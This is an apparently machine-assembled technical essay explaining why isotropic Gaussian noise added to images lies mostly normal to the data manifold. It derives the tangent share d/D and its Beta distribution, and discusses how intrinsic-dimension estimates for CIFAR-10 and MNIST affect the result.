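# Why isotropic random perturbations mostly probe directions normal to the data manifold

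## Data manifolds, random noise and three measures of sensitivity

An isotropic random perturbation is a random change to an input that has the same strength in every direction of the input space. The usual example is Gaussian noise on an image, which shifts each pixel by a small, independent random amount. Researchers add such noise to the inputs of a neural network, such as one that scores an image for each of ten categories, and use the change in the output to measure the network's sensitivity. Many of them also assume that real data occupy only a thin, curved surface inside the input space. If so, the noise mostly pushes inputs away from the surface, because far more directions lead off it than along it. The measurement then mostly tests how the network responds to inputs moving off the surface.

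### The manifold hypothesis

A greyscale picture of a face, 64 pixels wide and 64 high, consists of 4,096 brightness values, so it is a single point in a space with 4,096 axes. In *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) used 698 such pictures of one computer-rendered face. The pictures differed only in how far the head turned left or right, how far it tilted up or down, and where the light came from. Those three numbers determine the whole picture, so the 698 points lie on a three-dimensional surface inside the 4,096-dimensional space. A slight change of pose or light moves a point a short way along this surface.

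The ambient dimension, D, is the number of input coordinates, here 4,096. The intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent ways the data can vary locally, here 3. The surface is called the data manifold. A manifold is, loosely, a shape that looks flat when one zooms in far enough, as the surface of the Earth does. For a colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, D is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Several papers instead write d for the ambient dimension and k for the intrinsic one.

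In *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022) analysed images of a car taken from camera positions 5 degrees apart around a circle. Each image has 110,592 pixels, but one number, the camera angle, explains most of the differences between them. The images form an irregular loop when plotted on their three main axes of variation. This one-dimensional loop bends through many more than three dimensions, since the first 20 axes together cover only 91.5% of the variance. Counting the straight axes needed to describe a data set is therefore a poor way to find the manifold's dimension d.

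The manifold hypothesis generalizes from cases like these. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) describes it as the hypothesis that "data tend to lie near a low dimensional manifold". This is true by construction for the rendered face, but it is an assumption for photographs in general, where nobody can list all the factors.

There are decent reasons to make the assumption. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) points out that filling a grid with random pixel values will, for all practical purposes, never produce a natural image, so natural images must be extremely sparse in the input space. Yet one can always deform a natural image slightly and get another. The survey also argues that standard methods for learning a distribution need a number of examples that grows exponentially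 with the dimension, so networks could hardly succeed if that dimension were D. This second argument shows that the data have some structure for networks to exploit, but not that the structure is a manifold. Direct estimates also put d for image collections orders of magnitude below D.

Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, think the manifold hypothesis is misnamed. A manifold must have the same dimension everywhere and no branches. Three lines that meet like the letter Y are one-dimensional but not a manifold, while a 999,999-dimensional sphere in a million-dimensional space is a manifold but not low-dimensional. Jones and Lanners say that most real data have branches and varying dimension. Handwriting seems to be an example. When Tenenbaum and colleagues mapped 1,000 handwritten 2s, they found thin tendrils sticking out of a higher-dimensional mass. Each tendril followed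 an extra stroke or ornament as it became more exaggerated. Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, concluded from tests on common image collections that several disconnected manifolds of different intrinsic dimensions describe the data better than a single manifold.

The assumption can fail more badly outside images. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports that the vectors representing words and word fragments in a language model fail statistical tests for a smooth, regular manifold. These results imply that irregular points exist but don't show what type they are.

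Most of these objections do not affect the geometry of random noise, which requires only a flat, d-dimensional approximation to the data at the point where the noise is added. The dimension d may differ from one image to the next. The geometry breaks down at a branch point, where no single flat approximation exists. It is also an idealization for data that lie near a manifold instead of exactly on it, as photographs with a little sensor noise presumably do.

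### Tangent and normal directions

A tangent direction at a data point runs along the manifold there. For the face, one tangent direction is the pattern of pixel changes caused by a very slight turn of the head, with some pixels brightening and others darkening in fixed proportions. Changes in pose and light give three such patterns, whose combinations form a flat three-dimensional space called the tangent space. A normal direction is at right angles to all tangent directions. The face picture has 4,096 − 3 = 4,093 independent normal directions, and a fine random speckle is almost entirely a combination of these. In the simplest example, the circle in *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (2026), the tangent direction at a point is along the line that touches the circle there, and the normal direction is along the line from that point through the centre.

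Any perturbation δ of a data point splits in exactly one way into a tangent part and a normal part. To compute them, choose d unit vectors that are perpendicular to one another and span the tangent space, and make them the columns of a matrix T with D rows. The matrix P = TTᵀ then projects onto the tangent space. The tangent part is Pδ and the normal part is (I − P)δ, where I is the identity matrix. Because the two parts are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up:

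‖δ‖² = ‖Pδ‖² + ‖(I − P)δ‖²

The fraction ‖Pδ‖² / ‖δ‖² is the tangent share of the perturbation. Some papers report its square root, including *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022), which tests whether explanations of a network's decisions point along the manifold. A tangent share of 0.01 would appear in its charts as 0.1.

Isotropic noise has the same variance σ² in every direction. The standard example is Gaussian noise δ ~ N(0, σ²I), which has an independent component with mean zero and variance σ² in each of the D coordinates. For any unit vector v, the component vᵀδ has variance σ²‖v‖² = σ², so the direction "head turns slightly left" receives as much noise, on average, as any single speckle pattern. Most of the noise is normal to the manifold only because there are 4,093 normal directions and 3 tangent directions. On average,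 the tangent directions receive a share d/D of the noise's squared length.

### Three measurements

To measure accuracy under random noise, one adds Gaussian noise to every test image and counts how often the classifier's top answer is still correct. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,174 pretrained vision models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It also ranked the models by accuracy before and after adding the noise and treated a rise in rank as a sign of robustness, so that a model that starts out more accurate does not automatically count as more robust. This accuracy is a single percentage for one chosen σ. It combines the effects of noise in all directions, and it changes only when the noise alters the top answer.

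The average Jacobian norm measures sensitivity with derivatives instead of finite noise. Entry (i, j) of the input Jacobian J is the rate at which output i changes as input coordinate j increases. A ten-category classifier for CIFAR-10 has a Jacobian with 10 rows and 3,072 columns. A small perturbation δ changes the output by approximately Jδ. When there is only one output, J is a single row, the gradient g. The Jacobian norm ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) averaged the Jacobian norm of the class probabilities over test images and studied it as a predictor of generalization, meaning accuracy on images outside the training set. The computation needs no labels. For very small isotropic Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the expected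 squared change in the output is σ²‖J‖², because the cross terms between coordinates average to zero and leave only the squared entries. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) uses the same quantity to measure how strongly a world model (a network that predicts how its surroundings will change) amplifies noise in its observations. The paper estimates the norm by multiplying the Jacobian by a handful of vectors, which avoids building the full matrix.

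One measure of sensitivity is the distance in input space from an image to the decision boundary, the surface where two categories tie. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation as the shortest input change that alters the classifier's label, so its length equals this distance. The paper compares this length with a random counterpart to measure the gap between random and worst-case robustness. The random length is found by drawing a direction uniformly at random, moving the image forwards and backwards along it until the label changes, and recording the shorter of the two distances. The worst-case length is harder to compute because no formula gives it for a deep network, so one has to search for it, usually by following gradients. A search can overestimate this length but never underestimate it, so a weak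 search makes a network look more robust than it is. Each distance in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which combines several such searches, is therefore an upper bound on the true one.

### Two senses of "off the manifold"

Papers on all three measurements use the phrase "off the manifold", and they use it for two different things.

In one sense, "off-manifold" describes the location of an input that does not lie on the manifold. Such inputs arise when researchers test which parts of an image matter to a network by setting pixels to zero, blurring them, or filling them with values from elsewhere in the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that these altered inputs typically lie far from the data, and that the network's output there is extrapolation because it never trained on anything like them. Novak and colleagues also use the term for locations. They computed the Jacobian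 norm along ellipses through the input space, some random and some passing through three training images. An ellipse through training images touches the data at three known points and strays from them in between, so it allows a comparison of the network's sensitivity near real images and far from them.

In its other sense, "off-manifold" describes a direction. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, call a noise vector u at a data point off-manifold when its tangent part is zero, Pu = 0, and on-manifold when its normal part is zero. The noise can be arbitrarily small, and as its size goes to zero, only the derivative at the data point matters.

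Sensitivity measured at a point on the manifold differs from sensitivity along the manifold. The Jacobian norm at a real test image, for example, is measured on the manifold, but it combines the network's sensitivity over all D input dimensions, nearly all of which are normal to the manifold. When Novak and colleagues compare sensitivity "on and off" the manifold, they are comparing places, and their number at each place includes both tangent and normal directions.

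A tangent step of finite length can also leave the manifold, and a normal step can land on it. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent step of 0.1 ends about 0.005 outside the circle, while a normal step of 0.1 ends 0.1 away. But a normal step of length 2, inwards through the centre, lands on the opposite side of the circle. How long a normal step can safely be depends on the manifold's reach, the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. For this circle the reach is 1, because the centre is equally close to every point of the circle. Srinivas and colleagues note that, for images too, the less the manifold curves, the more normal noise one can add before reaching another part of it.

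When the manifold is known, one can check both senses on the same image. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a data set of letters from 1,000 fonts with known shifts, rotations and distortions, so they knew the manifold exactly. After perturbing a letter, they searched for the nearest point on the manifold and measured the distance to it. This distance is close to the full length of the perturbation when the perturbation is almost entirely normal to the manifold, and near zero when the altered image is still on the manifold, as a different version of the letter.

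### What the measurements leave open

Accuracy under random noise, the average Jacobian norm and the random-direction distance all start from real images and weight every direction equally. Nearby real images differ from each other along tangent directions, while almost all of the noise is normal. A classifier whose answers do not change under noise may have learned something useful about faces, or it may only be ignoring speckle. Telling these apart requires the tangent share of the network's response, α, as well as that of the noise. Here α is the fraction of the squared Jacobian norm that lies along tangent directions, ‖JP‖² / ‖J‖², or ‖Pg‖² / ‖g‖² for a single output. The noise's average tangent share depends only on d and D, whereas α also depends on the network.

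## Calculating how much of the noise lies along the manifold

The tangent share of isotropic noise is d/D on average, which follows from a few lines of linear algebra. Individual draws vary around this average by a relative amount that depends mainly on d.

### The average share

Let δ be noise with mean zero, variance σ² in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates, so that its covariance matrix E[δδᵀ] is σ²I. Its tangent part is Pδ, where P = TTᵀ. Since P is symmetric, and projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once (P² = P), the squared length of the tangent part is

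‖Pδ‖² = δᵀPδ = trace(Pδδᵀ)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the last step uses the rule trace(AB) = trace(BA). Taking the average over the noise replaces δδᵀ with σ²I:

E‖Pδ‖² = σ² trace(P)

By the same rule, trace(P) = trace(TTᵀ) = trace(TᵀT). The columns of T are d perpendicular unit vectors, so TᵀT is the d × d identity matrix, which has trace d. The tangent part therefore has an average squared length, or energy, of σ²d. Replacing P with I gives σ²D for the whole noise vector, which leaves σ²(D − d) for the normal part. The tangent part's share of the total energy is d/D.

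For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072, and d is about 28 according to estimates based on the distances between neighbouring images. The tangent share is then 28/3,072, or 0.91%. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.1, the noise has an average energy of 30.72, of which 0.28 is tangent. The average split is the same for non-Gaussian noise with the same covariance, such as noise that adds either +σ or −σ to each pixel at random.

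People often treat the tangent share as zero. *Denoising* (2024) equates adding noise to an image with "orthogonal perturbation away from the manifold". *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) more cautiously describes Gaussian noise as almost perpendicular to the manifold with high probability. Both descriptions are good approximations only when d is far smaller than D. The experiments in *Staying on the Manifold* use surfaces in three-dimensional space, where d/D is 2/3 and most of the noise is tangent. The usual drawing of a data manifold, a curved sheet in a three-dimensional box, has the same ratio, so it overstates the tangent share for data with d far smaller than D.

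For some purposes the tangent remainder is negligible. *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising* (2026) analyses networks that learn to recover clean data from noisy data. Such a network can use the shape of the manifold to correct the normal part of the noise. It cannot correct the tangent part this way, because a small tangent step leads to another plausible data point. The leftover error in the paper is of order dσ²/D, where σ² appears to be the energy of the whole noise vector rather than the variance per coordinate. If so, the leftover error is the tangent energy.

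### Energy and length

The tangent part of CIFAR-10 noise has 0.91% of the energy but about 9.5% of the length, because length is the square root of energy. With σ = 0.1, the whole noise vector is about 5.5 long and its tangent part about 0.53. The normal part has 99.5% of the length. The two length percentages add up to more than 100 because the parts are perpendicular, like the short sides of a right triangle. "Almost perpendicular" here means an angle of about 84.5 degrees between the noise and the tangent space.

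Energy is the natural measure for dividing the noise into parts, because the energies of the parts add up to the total. But for small perturbations the change in a network's output is proportional to the perturbation's length, so the tangent component, which has 9.5% of the noise's length, matters considerably more than you would expect from its 0.9% share of the energy.

### How much single draws vary

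For Gaussian noise one can work out the whole distribution of the share. Isotropic Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation, so one may rotate the axes until the first d of them span the tangent space. The tangent energy is then a sum of d squared independent Gaussian variables, and the normal energy is a sum of the other D − d. Divided by σ², the two sums follow chi-squared distributions with d and D − d degrees of freedom. Call them A and B. The tangent share is A/(A + B), and a ratio of this form follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

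tangent share ~ Beta(d/2, (D − d)/2)

The same ratio appears in fields that have nothing to do with images. *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics*, a dissertation, gives the mean and the variance, which in the notation used here are

mean = d/D, variance = d(D − d) / (D²(D/2 + 1))

The noise level σ cancels out of the share. The combinatorics paper *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025) also proves that the share is independent of the vector's total length, so rescaling every Gaussian noise vector to the same length before adding it does not affect the share. The random directions that Fawzi and colleagues draw to measure distances to the decision boundary have the same distribution of tangent shares as Gaussian noise.

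When D is much larger than d, the standard deviation is about √(2/d) times the mean, so D affects the mean but the relative scatter depends almost entirely on d. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is 0.24 percentage points, about a quarter of the mean. MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, has D = 784 and an estimated d of about 13. Its mean share is 1.66% and its standard deviation is 0.64 percentage points, so individual draws scatter more relative to the mean than they do for CIFAR-10.

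A simple bound limits how often the share strays far from d/D. It comes from Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, who wanted to show that one can map a set of points into far fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. Their proof projects a fixed vector onto a random subspace. As they point out, the projected length has the same distribution when the subspace is fixed and the vector is random, which is the situation of noise added at a data point. Fawzi and colleagues restate the bound in an appendix, with d for the ambient dimension and m for the dimension of the subspace. In the notation used here, for any β between 1 and D/d,

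P(share ≥ β·d/D) ≤ β^(d/2) · (1 + (1 − β)d/(D − d))^((D − d)/2) ≤ exp((d/2)(1 − β + ln β))

For β below 1, the same expressions bound the chance that the share is at most β·d/D.

The share is at least β·d/D exactly when S = D·A − βd·(A + B) is at least 0, or equivalently when exp(tS) is at least 1 for any fixed t > 0. Since exp(tS) is never negative, the probability that it reaches 1 is at most its mean, by Markov's inequality. S is a weighted sum of D independent squared Gaussians, so this mean is a product of D factors of the form 1/√(1 − 2s), where s is t times the weight of the corresponding term. Choosing the t that minimizes the product gives the first bound, and applying 1 + x ≤ eˣ to that bound gives the second.

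For CIFAR-10, the chance that a draw has at least twice the mean share is at most exp(14 × (1 − 2 + ln 2)), or about 1.4%. The longer expression lowers this bound only to 1.3%. *A stochastic subspace approach to gradient-free optimization in high dimensions* (2020) calculates such probabilities exactly from the cumulative Beta distribution, a function in most statistics software. For CIFAR-10 this gives about 0.12%, much lower than either bound. The chance that a draw has half the mean share or less is at most 6.7%, and the exact figure is about 1.3%.

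| Images | D | d | Mean share of energy | Standard deviation (points) | √(d/D), as a share of length | Twice the mean or more: bound | Twice the mean or more: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered face, 64 × 64 grey | 4,096 | 3 | 0.073% | 0.060 | 2.7% | 63% | 11% |
| MNIST | 784 | 13 | 1.66% | 0.64 | 12.9% | 14% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 28 | 0.91% | 0.24 | 9.5% | 1.4% | 0.12% |
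| CIFAR-10 enlarged to 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 28 | 0.23% | 0.061 | 4.8% | 1.4% | 0.13% |

For the rendered face, with d = 3, the bound on doubling is nearly useless, and about one draw in nine has at least twice the average share. Even twice the average is a very small share, though. By the same bound, fewer than one draw in three million has 1% or more of its energy along that manifold.

The scatter matters much less for a score averaged over a test set than for an experiment that uses one noisy copy of one image. If every image had d = 28, the average share over 10,000 independent draws would have a standard deviation of about 0.002 percentage points. The remaining uncertainty is in the value of d.

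### A single direction

As in the face example, each direction receives the same average share of the noise energy, whether it is tangent or normal. For CIFAR-10 this share is 1/D, or 0.033%, and the normal directions together receive 99.1% because there are 3,044 of them.

Isotropic noise therefore tests any particular normal direction only weakly. Suppose a classifier is very sensitive to one speckle pattern and indifferent to all others. The noise's length along that pattern is typically only about 1/√3,072, or 1.8%, of its total length. Any 28 perpendicular directions fixed before drawing the noise, even arbitrary speckle patterns, contain on average the same 0.91% of its squared length as the tangent space, because the share d/D depends only on the number of dimensions. The manifold only determines which d dimensions are of interest.

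### Image resolution

Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels raises D from 3,072 to 12,288 but adds no new content. If d stays at 28, the tangent share of the noise's squared length falls from 0.91% to 0.23%, and the tangent share of its length falls by half.

Good evidence supports holding d fixed in this case. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, resized images from eleven natural and medical collections to widths between 32 and 512 pixels and found that the estimated d barely changed. Their main estimator uses only the ratios between an image's distances to its nearest neighbours. Enlarging all the images multiplies these distances by roughly the same factor, which cancels in the ratios.

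*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), however, reports that shrinking images from MNIST and from KMNIST, a similar collection of Japanese characters, can lower the estimated d almost as fast as D, which would leave the share d/D nearly unchanged. The two results are compatible for MNIST, because Konz and Mazurowski only enlarged its images, which are originally 28 pixels wide. Enlarging an image adds pixels but no new ways for the picture to vary, while shrinking it can remove some. By the same reasoning, a photograph taken with a better camera may contain fine detail that a small copy lacks, so its d could be higher and its tangent share might fall by less than a factor of four.

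The effect of a given σ also depends on image resolution. Enlarging 32 × 32 images to 64 × 64 by replacing each pixel with a block of four identical pixels doubles the distance between any two images. The tangent part of the noise keeps its typical length of σ√d, so it now corresponds to half the change in pose or lighting. In this sense the same σ disturbs the image less at the higher resolution, even though the whole noise vector is twice as long.

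### Noise that is not isotropic

The derivation extends to noise with any covariance matrix Σ. Replacing σ²I with Σ gives an expected tangent energy of trace(PΣ) and an expected total of trace(Σ), so

expected tangent energy / expected total energy = trace(PΣ) / trace(Σ)

The numerator is the sum of the noise's variances along the d tangent directions. With Σ = σ²I, the ratio is d/D again. Jacobsen and colleagues project Gaussian noise onto the tangent space before adding it, which gives Σ = σ²P and a ratio of 1. For correlated noise, this ratio of two averages can differ somewhat from the average of the ratio over single draws, because a draw's tangent share and its total length need no longer be independent.

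Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, apply the same idea to a single direction. They scale Σ to have trace 1 and ask how much noise it takes to change the output of a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. The amount depends on the noise's variance along the classifier's weight vector. This variance is 1/D for isotropic noise, but it can be far larger or smaller when Σ favours some directions.

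Smooth noise is probably the most important practical case. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes across the whole picture (low frequencies) to pixel-by-pixel flicker (high frequencies). Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) show in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, while natural images concentrate in the low ones. In one experiment, they filtered Gaussian noise to keep only the lowest frequencies and rescaled it to a fixed length before adding it to CIFAR-10 images. Their narrowest filter keeps a 3 × 3 block of frequencies in each of the three colour channels, which leaves 27 independent directions out of 3,072.

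How much of this noise is tangent depends on how smooth the tangent directions are. Let c be the average fraction of a tangent direction's squared length that lies within those 27 directions. The formula then gives a tangent share of 28c/27. If c were 10%, the share would be about 10%, eleven times the figure for isotropic noise. If c were 50%, the share would be 52%. If the tangent directions overlapped with smooth patterns only as much as expected by chance, c would be 27/3,072 and the share would be 0.91%, the same as for isotropic noise. Yin and colleagues did not measure c, but it is probably well above chance, since changes of lighting or pose alter large areas of a picture together.

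The choice of noise also changed which network looked more robust. An ordinarily trained network made fewer than half as many errors under the smoothest noise as a network trained on noisy images or one trained on worst-case perturbations. But it did much worse than both under high-frequency noise of the same length.

Clipping can make isotropic noise anisotropic. Yin and colleagues add noise during training and then clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, as is common. A black pixel can then only get brighter, so it loses half of its noise energy on average. The clipped noise also has a nonzero mean, so Σ in the formula has to be replaced by the matrix of average products E[δδᵀ], which includes the effect of the mean. On MNIST, where most of each image is black, clipping changes the noise a lot and can move the tangent share away from d/D.

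Frequency content is at best a rough guide to tangent directions. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on images with Gaussian noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of simulated fog, and accuracy on the foggiest images fell from 74% to 46%. Noise can thus match a realistic change at every frequency and still be a poor substitute for it, so calculating the tangent share of smooth noise accurately requires an estimate of P.

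## Checking the intrinsic dimension and the size of the noise

The tangent share of 0.91% for CIFAR-10 is based on d = 28, an estimate from one of several methods. Other methods give values from 9 to 216 for the same images. The size of the noise also matters, because the tangent space approximates the manifold well only near the data point, and derivatives approximate the network well only for small changes to the input.

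### What the estimators count

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, applied three estimators to CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Local principal component analysis (local PCA) takes an image's nearest neighbours in the data set and counts the perpendicular directions that account for most of the spread among them. Maximum likelihood estimation uses the rate at which the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a curve, doubling the radius of a ball around a data point roughly doubles the number of other points inside it. On a sheet it gives four times as many, and on a d-dimensional surface 2^d times as many. If T_j is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that image is

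d ≈ 1 / [average of ln(T_k / T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1]

where the user chooses k, often between 3 and 20. The third estimator, TwoNN, uses only the two nearest neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, treat it as the special case k = 2. For TwoNN, d = 28 means that an image's second neighbour is on average only about 3.6% farther away than its first, while d = 9 means about 12%. Small errors in these ratios therefore cause large errors in d.

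*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) applies ordinary PCA to each whole data set to count the straight axes needed to capture a chosen fraction of the variance. For each of these counts, the table gives the share of isotropic noise that is tangent to the manifold.

| Method | CIFAR-10: d | Share of energy | Share of length | MNIST: d | Share of energy | Share of length |
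|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local PCA | 9 | 0.3% | 5% | 38 | 4.8% | 22% |
| Maximum likelihood, k = 5 | 27.7 | 0.9% | 9% | 13.4 | 1.7% | 13% |
| TwoNN | 31.7 | 1.0% | 10% | 14.9 | 1.9% | 14% |
| PCA, 90% of variance | 98 | 3.2% | 18% | 86 | 11% | 33% |
| PCA, 95% of variance | 216 | 7.0% | 27% | 153 | 20% | 44% |

The PCA figures probably overestimate d, because a curved manifold, like the loop of car images, spans more linear dimensions than it has intrinsic ones. But d could still be larger than these figures, because the discarded 5% or 10% of the variance could include fine textures that vary independently.

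Across this range, at least 93% of the noise energy on CIFAR-10 and at least 80% on MNIST is normal to the manifold. All five methods also give MNIST a larger tangent share than CIFAR-10, although local PCA estimates a larger d for MNIST and the neighbour methods a smaller one. The range is too wide to support an argument that needs the exact share. For example, if 3% of a network's squared gradient length on CIFAR-10 lies along the manifold, that is ten times the noise's share when d is 9 but less than half of it when d is 216. The tangent part also can't be assumed negligible, because its length could be a quarter of the noise's.

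### Why neighbour-based estimates are probably too low

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, ran the maximum likelihood estimator on seven image collections. For ImageNet, with D = 150,528, the estimates of d were between 26 and 43, so the tangent share is 0.02% to 0.03%. For CIFAR-10, they ranged from 13 at k = 3 to 26 at k = 20. Three other estimators gave 7, 11 and 96 for CIFAR-10. The 11 came from TwoNN, which gave Haldar and colleagues 31.7, so even the implementation of a method can change the estimate threefold.

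They also tested the estimator on images whose dimension they could control. A generative network turned 128 random numbers into pictures of dogs, and they limited the dimension by fixing some of the numbers at zero. With 10 free numbers, the estimates settled near 10. With all 128 free and k = 20, the estimate was 31, slightly less than the 32 it gave for 64 free numbers. This suggests that the method saturates at around 30 for a sample of 10,000 images, although 128 is only an upper limit on the true dimension because the generator may not use all of its inputs independently.

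A test with added noise gives stronger evidence that the estimates of d are too low. Pope and colleagues added random noise with 256 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10 images, which guarantees that d is at least 256. At k = 5 the estimate rose only from 21 to 28. With 2,560 noise dimensions it reached 197, about one-thirteenth of the guaranteed minimum. The estimator needs close neighbours, and a dataset has too few of them when d is large. If d = 28, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour would take 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times as many images.

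Schulte and Rügamer found that the underestimation grows steeply with the true dimension, and noted that researchers usually treat such estimates as lower bounds. They also gave a reason to distrust comparisons between estimates, which is that the estimated dimension typically rises in the early layers of an ordinary neural network, even though the layers cannot raise the dimension of the data passing through them. Their argument is about a network's internal representations rather than raw pixels, but the estimators are the same.

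If the true d for CIFAR-10 were ten times the estimate of 28, the tangent share would be about 9%, so most of the noise would still be normal to the manifold.

The opposite error is also possible. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* tested eight estimators on the 698 rendered faces, whose dimension is 3 by construction.

This 2025 survey reports intrinsic dimension estimates of 3.5 from TwoNN and 4.3 from maximum likelihood, but 10 from local PCA and 25.7 from a variant of PCA that corrects for curvature. Using the last estimate would raise the tangent share from 0.07% to 0.63%. For images of the handwritten digit 1, whose dimension most researchers put between 8 and 11, the estimates ranged from 7.9 to 84.7.

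### Objections to a single d

The intrinsic dimension seems to differ between images in the same collection. When Haldar and colleagues ran their estimators on each CIFAR-10 category separately, maximum likelihood gave 18.3 for aeroplanes and 24.4 for trucks. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) estimates d for individual images from three collections and finds that it rises with visual complexity. An average share of 0.91% may therefore be too high for a plane against a clear sky and too low for a truck in a busy street.

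The dimension also depends on the scale at which it is measured. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) notes that every local estimator works at some neighbourhood size or noise level, and that its result depends on that choice. Neighbour methods work at the scale of the gaps between images, which are large, so they mostly miss fine variation such as small changes in the texture of grass.

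*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) measures dimension at much finer scales. They train a network to remove Gaussian noise from ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. On a flat d-dimensional surface, an ideal denoiser would leave only the noise tangent to the surface, whose average energy is σ²d. They therefore define the effective dimension around an image as the ideal denoiser's average squared error divided by σ².

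Their published denoising errors convert directly into an average effective dimension, which is about 60% of D at σ = 0.006, 27% at σ = 0.03 and 8% at σ = 0.18. Interpolation gives about 12% at σ = 0.1, roughly ten times what the neighbour methods give for CIFAR-10. Between σ = 0.00003 and σ = 0.1, the dimensions for individual images cover nearly the whole range. Pictures of a small object on a blank background are at the low end, and pictures full of dense texture are close to D.

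The estimated dimension falls as σ grows because each direction counts for less. Suppose that natural images vary along some direction with a Gaussian distribution of variance λ. The ideal denoiser leaves a mean squared error of σ²λ/(λ + σ²) there. This is λ/(λ + σ²) of the noise variance, so the direction counts as that fraction of a dimension. A faint texture pattern with a standard deviation of 0.03 is neither clearly tangent nor clearly normal, and it counts as half a dimension at σ = 0.03 but only 8% of one at σ = 0.1.

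I think this is the most serious objection to using d/D.

At σ = 0.1, about 88% of the noise energy counts as normal on average, so the general conclusion holds except for heavily textured images. At σ = 0.006, more than half of the noise would count as tangent. These estimates of the tangent share may be somewhat high, since a trained denoiser's average error is never lower than the ideal one's. The model also gives every possible image a nonzero probability, so the effective dimension must rise to D as σ approaches zero. Guth and colleagues caution that rounding pixels to 256 levels limits the resolution to a σ of about 0.003.

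Real data therefore have some thickness. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) proves its results for data exactly on a manifold and argues that data near one behave the same way when the added noise is well above the thickness. Camera noise adds to the thickness. *3L-D* (2026), a collection of scenes photographed in light ranging from daylight to near darkness, compares estimates of d between light levels but does not rely on their absolute values, partly because the estimators are sensitive to noise.

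Anyone who quotes d/D should say which estimator gave d and at what scale. This is especially important for the Jacobian norm, which has no noise level to set the scale.

### How far the noise moves an image

CIFAR-10 noise at σ = 0.1 is about 5.5 long, with a tangent part of about 0.53. The pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two images picked at random are typically √(2 × 3,072) × 0.25, or about 20, apart. Although the noise is more than a quarter as long as that, it doesn't carry one image a good part of the way to another.

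The noise does not leave the noisy image closer to another image than to the original, because it has no preferred direction. For another image at distance s from the original, that would happen only if the noise's component along the line between the two exceeded s/2. That component has a standard deviation of σ = 0.1. Even for an unusually near neighbour at s = 5, it would have to exceed 2.5, or 25 standard deviations.

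### Curvature and reach

A plane has infinite reach, and a circle or sphere of radius R has reach R. Liu, Havrilla and colleagues (2023) note in *Deep Nonparametric Estimation of Intrinsic Data Structures by Chart Autoencoders* that any input closer to the manifold than the manifold's reach can be written in exactly one way as its nearest manifold point plus a normal step from there. *Estimation of Local Geometric Structure on Manifolds from Noisy Data* (2025) accordingly uses the reach as the upper limit on noise that leaves the manifold's shape recognizable. The reach also limits the manifold's curvature to at most 1/reach.

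A sphere shows what this means for tangent noise. From a point on a sphere of radius R, take a straight tangent step of length t. The end point is √(R² + t²) from the centre, so it is outside the sphere by

√(R² + t²) − R ≈ t²/(2R)

For a step of t = 0.53 and R = 10, the gap is 0.014, under 3% of the step. For R = 2.5, it is 0.055, about a tenth of the step. For R = 0.5, it is 0.23, so a "tangent" step is largely a step off the manifold.

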